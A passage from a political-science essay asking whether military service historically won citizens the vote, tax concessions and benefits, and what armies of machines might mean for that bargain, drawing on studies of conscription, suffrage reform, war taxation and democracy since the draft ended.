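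Training foreign officers seems to carry a particular risk. In *When human capital threatens the Capitol* (2017), Savage and Caverley argue that a government can divert money or equipment to protect itself against a coup, whereas skills belong to the officers who learn them. They studied US training from 1970 to 2009 and report in Trinity College Dublin's *Europe is training military forces in weak states* (2017) that about 5 percent of countries that received it had a military-backed coup attempt, compared with 2.7 percent of those that did not. After statistical adjustments, training roughly doubled the typical country's yearly risk of a coup, from 1 to 2 percent. Over ten years, that would raise the chance of at least one coup from about 10 to 18 percent.

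The United States does not choose its trainees at random, so some of this association may reflect the kinds of country it wants to help. The content of the training also matters. *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization* (Scharpf and Savage 2025) uses records of 22,000 course attendances at the School of the Americas, a US Army school for Latin American soldiers. Courses on fighting insurgents increased soldiers' influence over politics, while courses on conventional war stabilized civilian control. Armies trained to look for enemies among their own population are apparently more likely to seek a role in government.

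Coups show who controls the army, which is only indirectly related to whether the government listens to its people. Dube and Naidu came closer to measuring the latter in *Bases, Bullets, and Ballots*, which compared Colombian municipalities with and without military bases as American aid rose and fell. Aid increased attacks by paramilitaries, who colluded with the army, but had no effect on attacks by guerrillas. Voter turnout also fell more in the municipalities with bases, especially where elections were contested. Dube and Naidu also used changes in American military aid outside Latin America, to reduce the chance that events in Colombia were driving both aid and violence. The turnout result comes from the 2010 version and is missing from the abstract of the 2014 version, so it deserves less weight than the result on attacks.

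These studies concern soldiers, and donated machines could have different effects. If Savage and Caverley are right that military skills raise the risk of a coup, a ruler who received drones that needed few trained officers might face a smaller risk than Diem did. He would have even less reason to bargain with his own people, though he would still depend on his patron for software, spare parts and replacements. The patron might use that dependence to demand better treatment of civilians, but Casey describes Cold War Washington as often satisfied with the outward forms of democracy and more concerned with fighting communism.

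### Wars paid for at the customs house

A government can also avoid a wide bargain by keeping its wars small. The sociologist Miguel Centeno made this argument about Latin America in *Blood and Debt* (2002). European wars often cost so much that governments had to tax their people directly, which required officials in every district. Latin American governments mostly fought limited wars and paid for them with customs revenue and foreign loans. A customs house at the main port could bring in a large income with a small staff. In Centeno's account, this is one reason the region's states remained fairly weak. War could strengthen them, but the gains often faded once the pressure passed.

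Centeno's argument is mainly about state-building, but it also implies that a government funded by import duties and loans from London bankers has little reason to make concessions to most of its people. Like an oil state, it needs little from them. It has to satisfy merchants and foreign lenders instead.

Luis Schenoni revised this account in *Bringing War Back In* (2024), arguing that nineteenth-century Latin American governments did expand their powers to prepare for war. In Schenoni's view, the outcome decided whether the expansion lasted, because victory strengthened the institutions that had fought the war and defeat discredited them. Chile, for example, came out of the War of the Pacific (1879–1883) much stronger than Peru and Bolivia, which it defeated.

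The revision is persuasive on state-building, because a comparison that doesn't separate winners from losers averages the winners' gains with the losers' losses. It supports the concessions claim less well. Victory made the Chilean state stronger but also less dependent on taxing Chileans. Chile gained the nitrate deserts of the north, and export duties on nitrate soon supplied about half the government's revenue, which allowed the government to abolish several domestic taxes.

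Automation could make this way of fighting more common. A government that wants to strike a weak neighbour might buy a few thousand drones on credit without imposing a new tax or conscripting anyone. The wars in Latin America give no reason to expect the same in a war between equals, where both sides keep replacing what they lose. Ukraine and Russia have found it expensive to buy machines in the quantities this requires.

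### Where a state would get an automated army

The political effects of an automated army depend on how the state obtains it. The table compares several ways of doing so, assuming that machines do nearly all the fighting.

| Source of the machines | Closest precedent | Whom the government must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Bought abroad with taxes | Dutch Republic | Sellers, lenders and taxpayers |
| Bought with export income or loans | Latin America's limited wars | Sellers, lenders and foreign customers |
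| Given by a patron | South Vietnam | The patron and whoever commands the machines |
| Made at home | Venice's shipyards | Taxpayers, lenders, firms and skilled workers |

Potential soldiers appear in none of the rows, and taxpayers appear in two. The Dutch case suggests that taxpayers have much more influence when they are few, rich and organized than when they pay a small duty on each loaf of bread. A rich democracy that built its own machines would belong in the last row. Its taxpayers could also vote the government out, which Dutch bread-buyers never could.

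Venice built most of its galleys in the Arsenal, a state shipyard that employed thousands of people. The republic could not easily replace its shipwrights, and it treated them well. They had secure employment and free wine, and they guarded the Great Council while it met, but they never got seats on it. People who are essential to making weapons can therefore win good terms for themselves without making the government accountable to anyone else. How much today's firms and engineers could withhold, though, depends on conditions Venice did not face.

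### Why hired armies lost

Tilly argued that rulers gave up mercenaries because, as armies grew, hired troops became too expensive and too dangerous to the governments that employed them. Poor fighting was not the reason. Unpaid troops might mutiny, change sides or plunder the nearest town. Spain's unpaid soldiers sacked Antwerp in 1576 and killed several thousand people, which pushed provinces that had stayed loyal into alliance with the Dutch rebels. Men recruited at home were usually cheaper, and a government that could draw on its whole population could replace its losses for longer.

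Mass armies then spread through competition, because a state that kept a small hired force risked defeat by a neighbour with a mass army. French armies enlarged by the Revolution's levies overran the Dutch Republic in 1795, and the old governments of Venice and Genoa fell in 1797. All three were already declining powers, so their collapse is weak evidence that their method of raising armies was to blame. Prussia's reforms after its defeat at Jena are a better example, because a major military power concluded that it had to change how it recruited.

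Scale can explain why granting citizens rights replaced hiring mercenaries as the easier way to raise an army. A ruler who wants a few thousand mercenaries can hire the ones who ask for the least pay. If he wants hundreds of thousands, he has to outbid other employers and attract men who would rather do something else, so the pay per soldier rises. Granting citizens the vote, by contrast, requires about the same concession from the ruler however many of them it persuades to serve.

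The following table extends the earlier invented example, with totals in billions. Willing citizens still cost 25,000 each, plus 2 billion for their rights. The price of a hired soldier rises from 20,000 to 35,000 and then 60,000 as the army grows. The price of a machine falls from 60,000 to 30,000 and then 20,000 as factories make more of them.

| Size of the army | Hired soldiers | Citizens, including their rights | Machines |
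|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 3.25 | 3 |
| 200,000 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 500,000 | 30 | 14.5 | 10 |

Mercenaries are the best choice for a small war but unworkable for a large one. A ruler who expects a large war should buy machines if they are available, and otherwise grant his citizens rights and call them up. The growing scale of war once favoured mass armies, and railways later encouraged that growth. The same growth would favour automation if machines did not become more expensive as a ruler bought more of them. But shortages of chips, explosives or rare metals could make the five-hundred-thousandth machine cost more than the first, as happened with mercenaries.

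Machines also avoid some of the other weaknesses of hired troops, who might sack a city if their wages were late. But a foreign supplier could cut off parts or software during a war, and an enemy might jam or hijack the machines, so a government could be as exposed as Venice was with Carmagnola.

At present, armies that combine machines with people have the advantage, as in Ukraine. A state that replaced its soldiers with drones now would probably lose to one that used both. But if machines could take and hold ground, a small rich state could again fight much larger ones, as the Dutch did.

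The same competition would put a government at a financial disadvantage if it kept rights that no longer helped to raise an army. In the example, it would spend 2 billion more than a rival that had never granted any. It might recover the money in other ways, such as by borrowing at lower interest. Holland could borrow at about 4 percent in the later seventeenth century, partly because its lenders trusted a government run by people like themselves. A state with a debt of 100 billion that pays 4 percent instead of 6 saves 2 billion a year, enough to cover the cost of the rights. But lenders care mostly about getting repaid, so cheap credit gives a government a reason to protect property and keep its promises to creditors, and much less reason to give a vote to people who have nothing to lend.

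## Whether military service won people political rights

The argument about machines depends on the historical claim that fighting for the state won people their rights. In *Forged Through Fire* (2017), the political scientists Ferejohn and Rosenbluth defend that claim using 2,500 years of Western history. They argue that the rich share power with the poor only when a foreign enemy makes the poor valuable as soldiers. Modern wars also required money from the rich, so lasting settlements gave the poor the vote and protected the property of the rich.

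The poor gained little where rulers could get an army some other way. Medieval lords relied on small forces of heavy cavalry. The law professor Brooks explains in *Democracy Is Dependent on War*, a review of the book, that later kings paid for soldiers with plunder from the New World or favours to merchants. Ferejohn expects automation to have a similar effect. In NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy*, he lists professional armies and robotics among the changes that "make ordinary people less important to defending the homeland".

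The book limits its claim that big wars bring democracy to a "Goldilocks zone" of countries that already had capable administrations, and to wars that were "horrendous but manageable with full mobilization", according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Forged Through Fire*. These limits make the theory harder to refute, because a defender can always say that a country that fought a huge war and stayed a dictatorship was outside the zone.

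### Athens and Britain

In 508 BC the aristocrat Cleisthenes promised political power to the Athenian public in return for help against a Spartan intervention. About 25 years later Athens built a large fleet, which eventually needed tens of thousands of rowers, many of them too poor to buy a foot soldier's armour. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth argue that wealthy Athenians put up with democracy because the city's survival depended on the rowers.

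The promise came before the fleet, so the rowers are a better explanation of why democracy lasted than of how it began. In 411 BC, during a long war with Sparta, oligarchs seized the government. The fleet, stationed at Samos, refused to obey them and elected its own commanders. The oligarchs fell within months, and Athens had its full democracy back the following year. The rowers had something the city needed (condition 2), could refuse to supply it (condition 3) and were all in one place (condition 5).

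Only about 12 percent of the population of Athens, all native-born men, had full political rights. Resident foreigners also rowed and fought for the city for generations, but never got the vote.

Britain introduced conscription in 1916. Two years later Parliament gave the vote to all men over 21 and to many women, which raised the electorate from about 8 million to 21 million. Parts of the law appear to reward military service. Men who had served in the war could vote at 19, while conscientious objectors lost the vote for five years. Parliament also had a practical reason to act, because voters previously had to have lived at one address for a year, and millions of soldiers had not.

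Britain had already raised most of its army by then, about half of it from volunteers, so it did not extend the vote to get men to enlist. It may have done so to reward them or to keep them fighting. Britain had also widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, while relying on volunteers. About 60 percent of men already had the vote in 1914, and the war completed the expansion.

### Conscription and the vote since 1817

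Ticchi and Vindigni model the vote as a promise to soldiers, and their historical evidence consists of case histories and dates. They list countries that adopted universal suffrage during or soon after the world wars. Four of these, Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands and Sweden, were neutral in the First World War, and their conscripts guarded the borders but did not fight. The threat of war might have been enough to win concessions, but nearly every European country faced some such threat, so the dates alone are weak evidence. Ticchi and Vindigni acknowledge that a careful quantitative test remained to be done.

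In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested whether military service won people political rights. Their sample was the 1,371 country-years since 1817 in which a country had not yet given all men the vote. Governments extended the vote to poorer men 47 times in this sample, first in Portugal in 1834 and last in Brazil in 1985. The researchers estimated the chance of an extension in a given year, adjusting for income, economic growth, urbanization, rural inequality and revenue from oil and minerals.

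| Chance of an extension in a given year | Without conscription | With conscription |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | About 1.5% | 2.3% |
| War | About 1.5% | 11.9% |

Only the wartime figure for countries with conscription differs reliably from the others. Over a four-year war, that figure would add up to a 40 percent chance of reform, compared with 6 percent in a country without conscription.

Ingesson and colleagues used the pattern to compare two explanations. If governments give men the vote to compensate them for risking their lives, reform should come during wars and benefit men. If governments fear armed men coming home, reform should come just after wars and include other changes, such as making the government answer to parliament. The results fit the first explanation better. Conscription did not make governments more likely to pass reforms that enfranchised only women. It also had no detectable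 effect on transitions from authoritarian rule to democracy, even just after a war.

This is good evidence for a link, but it probably rests on few reforms, since there were only 47 and most countries were at peace in most years. It also covers only the right to vote, not what the vote could achieve. Von Knebel cites the study to support the claim that armies helped produce democracy, but the study found no effect on democracy beyond the suffrage.

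Ingesson and colleagues attribute Germany's manhood suffrage of 1871 to conscription and the war with France. But Bismarck had already proposed the same suffrage in April 1866, before the wars with Austria and France, largely to outmanoeuvre Austria and the liberals. The parliament elected under it could not dismiss the chancellor. In Prussia, which had conscripted its men for a century, legislators voted down a more equal suffrage on the eve of the First World War. Ziblatt (2011) used that vote to test whether unequal landholding blocks democracy.

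War could also win representation for people who supplied money. In *Wars, Taxation and Representation*, Becker, Ferrara and colleagues studied German cities between 1250 and 1710. Cities that took part in wars developed larger councils, which were more likely to be elected and to include craft guild members. Temporary war taxes also became permanent. The study supports the "money" half of Ferejohn and Rosenbluth's thesis. But the guilds represented only part of a city's population, and a king could resist taxpayers more easily than a city council could.

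Another theory links war to the vote in a way that does not depend on soldiers. *Democracy and International Conflict* argues that poorer citizens pay a smaller share of the taxes that fund weapons, so an elite that lets them decide on military spending may be in a stronger position against its rivals. This reason for extending the vote would still apply if machines replaced soldiers. But the evidence for it comes from case studies of Britain, France and the United States, and no comparison across many countries yet supports it.

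### Fear of revolution

Elites might instead have given people the vote to avoid being overthrown. Fear of revolution is hard to measure, so *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) looks at how European governments responded to revolutions in other countries between 1820 and 1938. Revolutions abroad could encourage radicals at home and alarm those in power. On 18 March 1848, for example, the king of Denmark promised reform as revolution spread across Central Europe.

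Each additional revolution abroad was associated with an increase of almost 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and about 30 points in the long run. It also raised the odds of a suffrage reform by 75 percent. Ingesson and colleagues found that war multiplies the odds of reform by nearly six in a country with conscripts. About three revolutions abroad would have a similar effect, but this comparison is rough because the studies cover different countries and use different methods.

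Revolutions tend to come in waves, and something else in those years, such as liberal ideas spreading across the whole continent, might have caused the reforms. But Aidt and Jensen found that revolutions had a larger effect on nearby countries, which a continent-wide change in ideas does not easily explain. The result also holds for 1820 to 1913 alone, so it does not depend on the First World War.

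They also found some evidence that war led to reform. The two explanations are hard to separate in 1917–1919, because the revolutions in Russia and Germany were partly revolts by exhausted soldiers. They are also hard to separate in Denmark, where the constitution of 1849 carried out the king's promise but came in the middle of a war over Schleswig and in the same year as universal conscription.

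Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, used worldwide data and also concluded that governments enfranchised the poorer classes in response to revolutionary threats. Together, the two studies test this explanation much better than the gun ownership figures that led von Knebel to doubt it. If the studies are right, Noah Smith's fear theory describes the danger from automated armies better than Tilly's bargain does.

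### Women who did not fight

Women got the vote in many countries soon after a war, although very few had been conscripts. Hicks (2013), in *War and the political zeitgeist*, found that in the twentieth century, countries that fought external wars were more than twice as likely to give women the vote afterwards. Women's war work is one possible reason. President Woodrow Wilson asked the US Senate in 1918 to support women's suffrage as a war measure, and some campaigners threatened to do less for the war effort unless women got the vote.

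Women's war work did not reliably win them the vote. Most women in Britain's munitions factories were too young to benefit from the 1918 law, which gave the vote only to women over 30 who met a property test. French women did similar work, but the Senate rejected votes for women in 1922, and they did not get the vote until 1944. Women in New Zealand (1893), Finland (1906) and Norway (1913) got the vote before the First World War began.

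War may also have indirectly helped women gain political rights. Tripp, a political scientist, points to the empires that collapsed after the two world wars. The states that replaced them had to write their own election laws and could include women from the start.

Electoral calculation probably mattered more in many countries. Teele (2020) calculates in *Women & the Vote* that women won the vote gradually, after some men already had it, in 44 percent of the countries that enfranchised them. In these countries, reform depended on politicians who faced competition and expected women to support their party. A conqueror or colonial power imposed women's suffrage in another 28 percent. Braun and Kvasnicka (2010) found in *Men, Women, and the Ballot* that a shortage of women was the most important reason the western states and territories enfranchised women before the rest of the United States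 did.

In 1917 the Canadian government needed more soldiers, but many voters opposed conscription, so it changed who could vote. It gave the vote to everyone in the armed forces, including nurses and Indigenous soldiers, and to soldiers' wives, mothers and sisters. It took the vote away from conscientious objectors and many immigrants from enemy countries. These changes rewarded service, but they also added likely supporters of conscription to the electorate and removed likely opponents.

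### Conscripts who won no effective vote

Defeat in the Crimean War led Russia to free its serfs in 1861, and universal conscription followed in 1874. Conscripts gained personal freedom but had no national parliament. The tsar granted one only after the revolution of 1905, and in 1907 he changed the election law to favour landowners. Russia mobilized about 15 million men in the First World War without offering them a real share of power. In early 1917 the soldiers stationed in the capital joined a revolt, and the monarchy fell. Soldiers voted in a free national election that November, but the Bolsheviks closed the elected assembly after one meeting.

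About 34 million people served in the Soviet armed forces during the Second World War. They already had the vote under the 1936 constitution, but elections offered only one candidate. Stalin made some concessions during the war, such as allowing the Orthodox Church to choose a new patriarch, but he relied heavily on force. Officers sent offenders to penal units and posted detachments behind the lines to stop retreats. Surrender was also dangerous, since about 3 million Soviet prisoners died in German captivity.

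Ferejohn and Rosenbluth acknowledge, in a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, that dictators can raise huge armies by "instilling fear, promising economic benefits, and appealing to national pride". But they present Hitler and Stalin as examples of the military limits of dictatorship. Stalin is an unconvincing example, because the Soviet army inflicted most of Germany's military losses and captured Berlin, though with a great deal of American equipment.

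North Korea has roughly 1.2 million people in its armed forces, almost 5 percent of its population and nearly twice Ukraine's mobilization rate. Many of the men serve for eight years or more, yet the country's elections offer no choice. This contradicts the idea that a government with a mass army has to listen to its people. It is still consistent with the narrower finding that conscription helps only in wartime, because North Korea has fought no large war on its own territory since 1953.

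In Finland, by contrast, people won the vote after the state had stopped conscripting them. Finland was then part of the Russian Empire, and many young Finns refused to report for the imperial army. In 1905 Russia accepted an annual payment instead of recruits. A general strike later that year forced the tsar to make concessions, and in 1906 Finland gave the vote to all adults, including women. The strike by workers and officials explains the reform more directly than the earlier refusal to serve does.

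### Black soldiers in the United States

About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army during the American Civil War. General William Sherman said that "the hand that drops the musket cannot be denied the ballot". In 1869 Congress passed the Fifteenth Amendment, which barred states from denying the vote because of race. Republicans argued that Black men had earned the vote by fighting, and also expected to receive most of the new votes.

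In 1877 the federal government stopped using troops to protect Black voters in the South, and southern states later introduced poll taxes, literacy tests and other barriers to voting. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. More than 350,000 Black Americans served in the First World War, and most of those who went home to the South still could not vote.

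The army's policies weakened Black Americans' position. They were underrepresented in the armed forces in every war before Vietnam because governments were reluctant to recruit them. The army could recruit white people instead (condition 6), and it sought Black soldiers more actively only when it ran short of men during the Second World War. In 1944 the Supreme Court struck down primary elections in which only white people could vote, and a *New York Times* columnist attributed the ruling to the shared sacrifices of wartime. But 20 years later, fewer than 7 percent of eligible Black residents of Mississippi were registered to vote. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 changed that, after a long campaign of protest.

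Black soldiers had won a right that later governments took back because doing so carried little risk. Black citizens were a minority in most states, and violence made it dangerous for them to organize. *How Has War Shaped American Democracy?* (Crawford and Evangelista, 2025) summarizes the political scientist Robert Lieberman's argument that the federal government's use of force at home has advanced democracy in only two periods, after the Civil War and after the Second World War. Black citizens' rights depended on this enforcement at least as much as on their military service.

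### Do the six conditions predict these outcomes?

The six conditions explain most of these cases, as the table shows.

| Case | How the conditions apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Athens, 411 BC | Rowers were essential, together and able to refuse | Democracy restored |
| Britain, 1918 | Soldiers were essential, and many workers belonged to unions | Vote for all men |
| Russia, 1914–1917 | Soldiers were essential and many deserted, but police broke up opposition | No concession, then revolution |
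| Soviet Union, 1941–1945 | Soldiers were essential, but refusing could be fatal | Small, temporary concessions |
| North Korea | Soldiers are essential but cannot refuse or organize | No effective vote |
| Black Americans, 1917–1918 | The army preferred white recruits, and violence deterred organizing | No vote in most of the South |
| Finland, 1906 | Russia had stopped conscripting Finns | Vote for all adults |

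Finland is the clear exception, since its people won the vote without supplying soldiers. The other rows fit the conditions, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who applies the conditions to North Korea already knows how it is governed. Someone who knows that a people won nothing can easily decide that they must have been unable to organize.

The conditions may show when a ruler should bargain, but not whether he will. In Russia in 1916, defeat would have been very damaging, the army needed millions of peasants and could not replace them with soldiers from elsewhere, and desertion was growing. An observer using the conditions might well have predicted a large concession, but the tsar refused to make one and lost the throne.

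Ingesson and colleagues came closer to a real prediction. They inferred from the theory that conscription should help men win the vote, particularly in wartime, which the data could have contradicted. But they recorded only whether an army used conscripts, not how easily those conscripts could desert or organize. A proper test of all six conditions would need measures from before each war, such as desertion rates, police numbers and union membership, scored by people who did not know what happened next.

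### Taxes and pensions

Mass wars may have changed who paid taxes more than who could vote. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argue that mobilization led people to demand higher taxes on the rich. If the state conscripted poor men's labour, it seemed fair to take more of rich men's wealth too, especially when some of them were profiting from the war. In the United States, for example, the top income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918.

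Scheve and Stasavage's wider research covers 20 countries over two centuries, according to Michigan Radio. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), they compared how inheritance taxes changed in countries that did and did not mobilize for mass war, and in countries that did and did not extend the suffrage. They found very strong evidence that mobilization raised these taxes and little evidence that wider suffrage did. Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar conclusion about income tax in rich countries, in work described in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). She counts a war as mass mobilization if more than 2 percent of the population served.

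These results fit poorly with Ticchi and Vindigni's model, in which soldiers value the vote because it lets them tax the rich. If the vote did not usually lead to higher taxes on the rich, it was a less valuable reward than the model assumes.

War debt could plausibly explain the taxes instead. Some governments owed more than 150 percent of a year's national income after the world wars, and the rich had the most money to take. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, separated the two explanations by comparing areas within England and Wales, since the whole country shared the debt but some areas lost many more men. The study matched the home addresses of more than 839,000 dead servicemen to parliamentary constituencies.

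Where the death rate among a constituency's conscripts was one percentage point higher, left-wing parties gained an extra 0.47 percentage points of the vote between 1918 and 1935. An increase of about 3 points in the death rate would have given them 91 more seats over the period, or 13 per general election. Members of parliament from the areas with the heaviest losses were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, and the effect was largest among Conservatives. Tchaouchev does not rule out that debt also mattered. Areas with heavy losses may also have differed from others in ways the study did not account for.

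The people in this study could already vote, and they used their votes to demand compensation. Without elections, the same grievance might have led to nothing, or to a revolt. Tchaouchev also cites research linking local war deaths in Germany to support for the extreme right, so grief did not always lead people to support the left.

Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to stop it. The current war in Ukraine does not clearly fit the theory that mass mobilization leads to higher taxes on the rich. Ukraine has more than 2 percent of its population in uniform, but in December 2024 it raised its flat military tax on most incomes from 1.5 to 5 percent. Russia, which has mobilized a smaller share of its population, introduced higher income tax rates for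 high earners a month later.

Some benefits went to the soldiers themselves. The United States gave pensions to Union veterans and their families, and by 1910 more than a quarter of American men aged 65 or over received one. After the Second World War, the G.I. Bill paid for veterans' education and guaranteed their home loans. These benefits are much more clearly linked to military service than the vote is, because the law named veterans as the recipients.

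Even these benefits depended partly on political power. Congress let local officials and banks run much of the G.I. Bill. A 1947 survey of 13 cities in Mississippi found that Black veterans had received 2 of the 3,229 home, farm and business loans guaranteed under the law. Black veterans had qualified for the loans by serving, but most of them could not vote out the officials who allowed this disparity.

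## What happened to rights after mass armies shrank

If governments respected rights mainly because they needed soldiers, rights should have weakened once armies shrank. The great powers have fought with much smaller armies since about 1970, so the period since then is the closest thing to a historical test of this prediction. The test is incomplete because governments still needed people to work and pay taxes, even when they drafted fewer of them.

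### Why armies grew and then shrank

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage asked why governments raised mass armies and later gave them up. They collected figures on the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, counting each country only while it ranked as a great power. Their main estimates use 443 cases of one country at war in one year. They revised the paper in 2013 and published it in a journal under the same title in 2014, with the same main conclusions.

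They attribute the rise and decline of mass armies to changes in transport. Before railways, an army mostly ate what it could find on the land it crossed, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Railways could carry far more food, ammunition and men to the front. A century later, guided weapons let a country hit distant targets without sending many soldiers near them.

They first tested whether wartime armies changed in size after three dates. The table shows the average change after each date, compared with the period before it.

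| Year | Reason for choosing it | Change in army size | Change in mobilization rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1789 | French Revolution | −24,000 | +0.3 points |
| 1859 | First major use of railways in war, by France in Italy | +2.03 million | +2.1 points |
| 1970 | Cruise missiles became practical weapons | −1.17 million | −2.0 points |

The changes after 1789 are too small and uncertain to distinguish from no change. The mobilization rate rose after 1859 and fell by almost as much after 1970, so on these figures the mass army lasted little more than a century.

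Many things changed in 1859 and 1970, so the researchers also measured the technologies directly. Each extra 1,000 kilometres of railway was associated with about 44,000 more troops in wartime, or 32,000 to 35,000 after adjusting for population, income, literacy, democracy and trends over time. The share of the population mobilized was 1.3 percentage points lower in countries with cruise missiles, or about 3 points lower after the same adjustments.

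The railway estimate would be misleading if governments had built railways in order to raise huge armies. But governments that expected a war tended to nationalize their railways and, with a few exceptions, did not build more track. Britain provides another check, since railways do little for a navy. Between 1813 and 1917 the British navy grew by a little over 150 percent and the army by 1,231 percent.

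Onorato and colleagues warn that the missile result is weaker than the railway result. Few great powers fought wars after 1970, and leaving out the two world wars removes the link between missiles and smaller forces, while the railway result mostly survives. Adding the adjustments raises the estimated effect of missiles on army size from roughly 400,000 troops to more than 3 million. Nuclear weapons give similar results to cruise missiles, so armies may have shrunk because nuclear weapons discouraged the kind of war that needed millions of men. Railways were associated with a shift to universal conscription, but missiles had no reliable link to its end.

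The figures for the French Revolution are surprising, because many scholars date the mass army from it. France had 364,000 soldiers in 1747 and 732,000 in 1794, about 2.7 percent of its population. By 1797 that share had fallen to 1.4 percent, which was normal for the eighteenth century. Napoleon's army reached 800,000 in 1812, but the French army of 1918 was 6.6 times as large. According to the *Online Appendix for Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, the Napoleonic figures are paper strengths, so the real army was probably smaller.

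Tilly thought that rulers turned to their own people for soldiers between about 1700 and 1850, but the great powers' average wartime mobilization rate rose only from 1.6 percent in the eighteenth century to 1.7 percent in the nineteenth. If soldiers gained bargaining power in that period, it was because rulers had fewer foreigners to hire, not because armies took a much larger share of the population.

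The same data partly support Tilly. Democracies at war mobilized a share of their population 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points larger than other great powers did, after adjusting for wealth and the other factors. That fits the idea that rights make people more willing to serve, though it doesn't show that governments granted the rights for that reason.

### Democracy after the draft

Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973. France and Spain ended conscription in 2001, Italy in 2005 and Germany in 2011. Some European governments have recently brought conscription back.

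None of these countries took the vote away from the people it no longer drafted, and some extended it. Britain lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969, nine years after its last call-up. The United States did the same in 1971, while it was still drafting 19-year-olds for Vietnam, and campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. The American reform looks like an exchange of votes for military service, but Britain made the same change when it no longer needed conscripts.

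Costa Rica went further and abolished its army in 1948. It gave women the vote the next year and has held competitive elections ever since. It could do without an army partly because a regional treaty offered it protection.

Democracy also spread quickly while the great powers' armies were shrinking. It began in Portugal in April 1974, continued through southern Europe and Latin America, and reached eastern Europe after 1989. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political freedom, counted 69 electoral democracies among 167 countries in 1989 and 120 among 192 a decade later.

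The army still mattered in Portugal. More than 2 percent of the country's people were in uniform, many of them conscripts fighting colonial wars in Africa, and officers tired of those wars overthrew the dictatorship. In *Institutional Arsenals for Democracy?*, Powell examined more than 170 coups and found that conscript armies were more likely than others to oversee a move to democracy afterwards. However, Ingesson and colleagues found no sign that conscription protects existing democracies from coups.

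Small armies may also be a result of democracy. Blum (2020) estimates that countries that became democratic in this period cut defence spending as a share of GDP by about 10 percent, or 20 percent when Blum uses the spread of democracy within a region to separate cause from effect. The end of the Cold War also encouraged both elections and smaller armies. We therefore can't conclude from the timing that shrinking armies helped democracy, but it is strong evidence against the idea that they quickly destroy it.

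Avoiding a mass army may even have protected freedom. In 1941 the political scientist Harold Lasswell feared that constant preparation for war would produce "garrison states", run by specialists in violence. As Crawford and Evangelista recount, Aaron Friedberg later argued that the United States avoided becoming one during the Cold War partly because it relied on nuclear weapons and did not have to mobilize its whole society. The Soviet Union kept a huge conventional army and became a garrison state. If Friedberg is right, a state that replaces soldiers with weapons can lose a reason to control its people as well as a reason to please them.

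The gains did not last everywhere. By 2024 the level of democracy experienced by the average person in the world had fallen to about its 1985 level, according to the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group. The countries where democracy has declined have very different histories of conscription, so the decline may not be a delayed effect of smaller armies.

| Country | Conscription | Democracy began to decline |
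|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Still in force | Around 2010 |
| Hungary | Ended in 2004 | 2010 |
| India | None since independence | Mid-2010s |
| United States | Ended in 1973 | Mid-2010s |

These are only examples, but anyone who attributes the decline to the end of the draft has to explain why it came six years after the draft ended in Hungary, more than forty years after it ended in the United States, and while conscription continued in Turkey.

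Governments also kept spending on their people. Across the rich countries of the OECD, public social spending rose from about 15 percent of national income in 1980 to about 20 percent in 2019. In France it rose from about 28 percent when conscription was ending to about 31 percent in 2019. Much of the increase went to pensions and health care for ageing populations, so it does not mean that governments became more generous to each person.

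Taxes on the rich, however, fell. The top rate of income tax dropped from 70 percent in 1980 to 28 percent in 1988 in the United States, and from 83 percent to 40 percent in Britain over about the same period. Scheve and Stasavage had found that mass mobilization pushed such taxes up, so one would expect this concession to fade the most without it. Inflation, slow growth, and the ease of moving money abroad also gave governments reasons to cut these rates. Still, the cuts are the best evidence that a concession people won through mass war weakened after mass armies were gone.

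The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is a study of citizens' trust in the state. *Military Culture and Institutional Trust* (Bove, Di Leo and Giani, 2022) compared the last men drafted in 15 European countries that ended conscription with the first men exempted, who were only slightly younger. The drafted men trusted their country's institutions substantially less. Women of the same ages showed no such difference, so some other change at the time is unlikely to explain the gap.

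Ending the draft therefore did not make these men feel more distant from the state. But people can trust a government that ignores them, so their trust does not show that the government is responsive. A better test of responsiveness would compare how closely policy followed public opinion before and after each country ended conscription.

### Why rights did not collapse

Governments may have kept respecting rights because they still needed workers and taxpayers. An American who was never drafted after 1973 still went to work and paid income tax. The ruler in the earlier invented example also kept granting rights after machines took over the fighting. If so, we can learn little from the last fifty years about what will happen once AI also replaces workers. Rights would start to weaken when most people's work lost its value, and people who still had scarce skills would keep theirs longest.

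Pensioners don't fit this explanation well. Most neither fight nor work, yet in rich democracies they have kept the vote and receive a large share of public spending. Their savings and taxes give them some economic importance, and workers want good pensions because they expect to retire. But the simplest reason politicians look after pensioners is that so many of them vote.

That points to another explanation, that institutions outlast the reasons for creating them. Once every adult can vote, parties compete for everyone's support, so rights are politically difficult to revoke even when a government no longer has any military reason to grant them. Costa Rica fits this explanation well. If it is right, people in established democracies will mostly keep their rights after AI replaces workers, while dictatorships will have little reason to grant new ones.

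Hungary fits neither explanation well. After 2010 its government weakened the courts and the independent press, even though it still depended on Hungarians to work and pay taxes, and the institutions were supposed to be able to defend themselves. People's economic leverage does not guarantee that a government will respect their rights or that institutions will survive. Hungary's institutions were only about twenty years old, which may have made them easier to dismantle.

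Alternatively, rights may depend on mass armies but take generations to weaken. In the early 1970s more than 70 percent of members of the US Congress were veterans, compared with fewer than 20 percent today. As politicians who served alongside men from other classes retire, their successors may feel less obliged to men from those classes. If so, the decline has already begun, and replacing workers would speed it up. The lower taxes on the rich fit this account.

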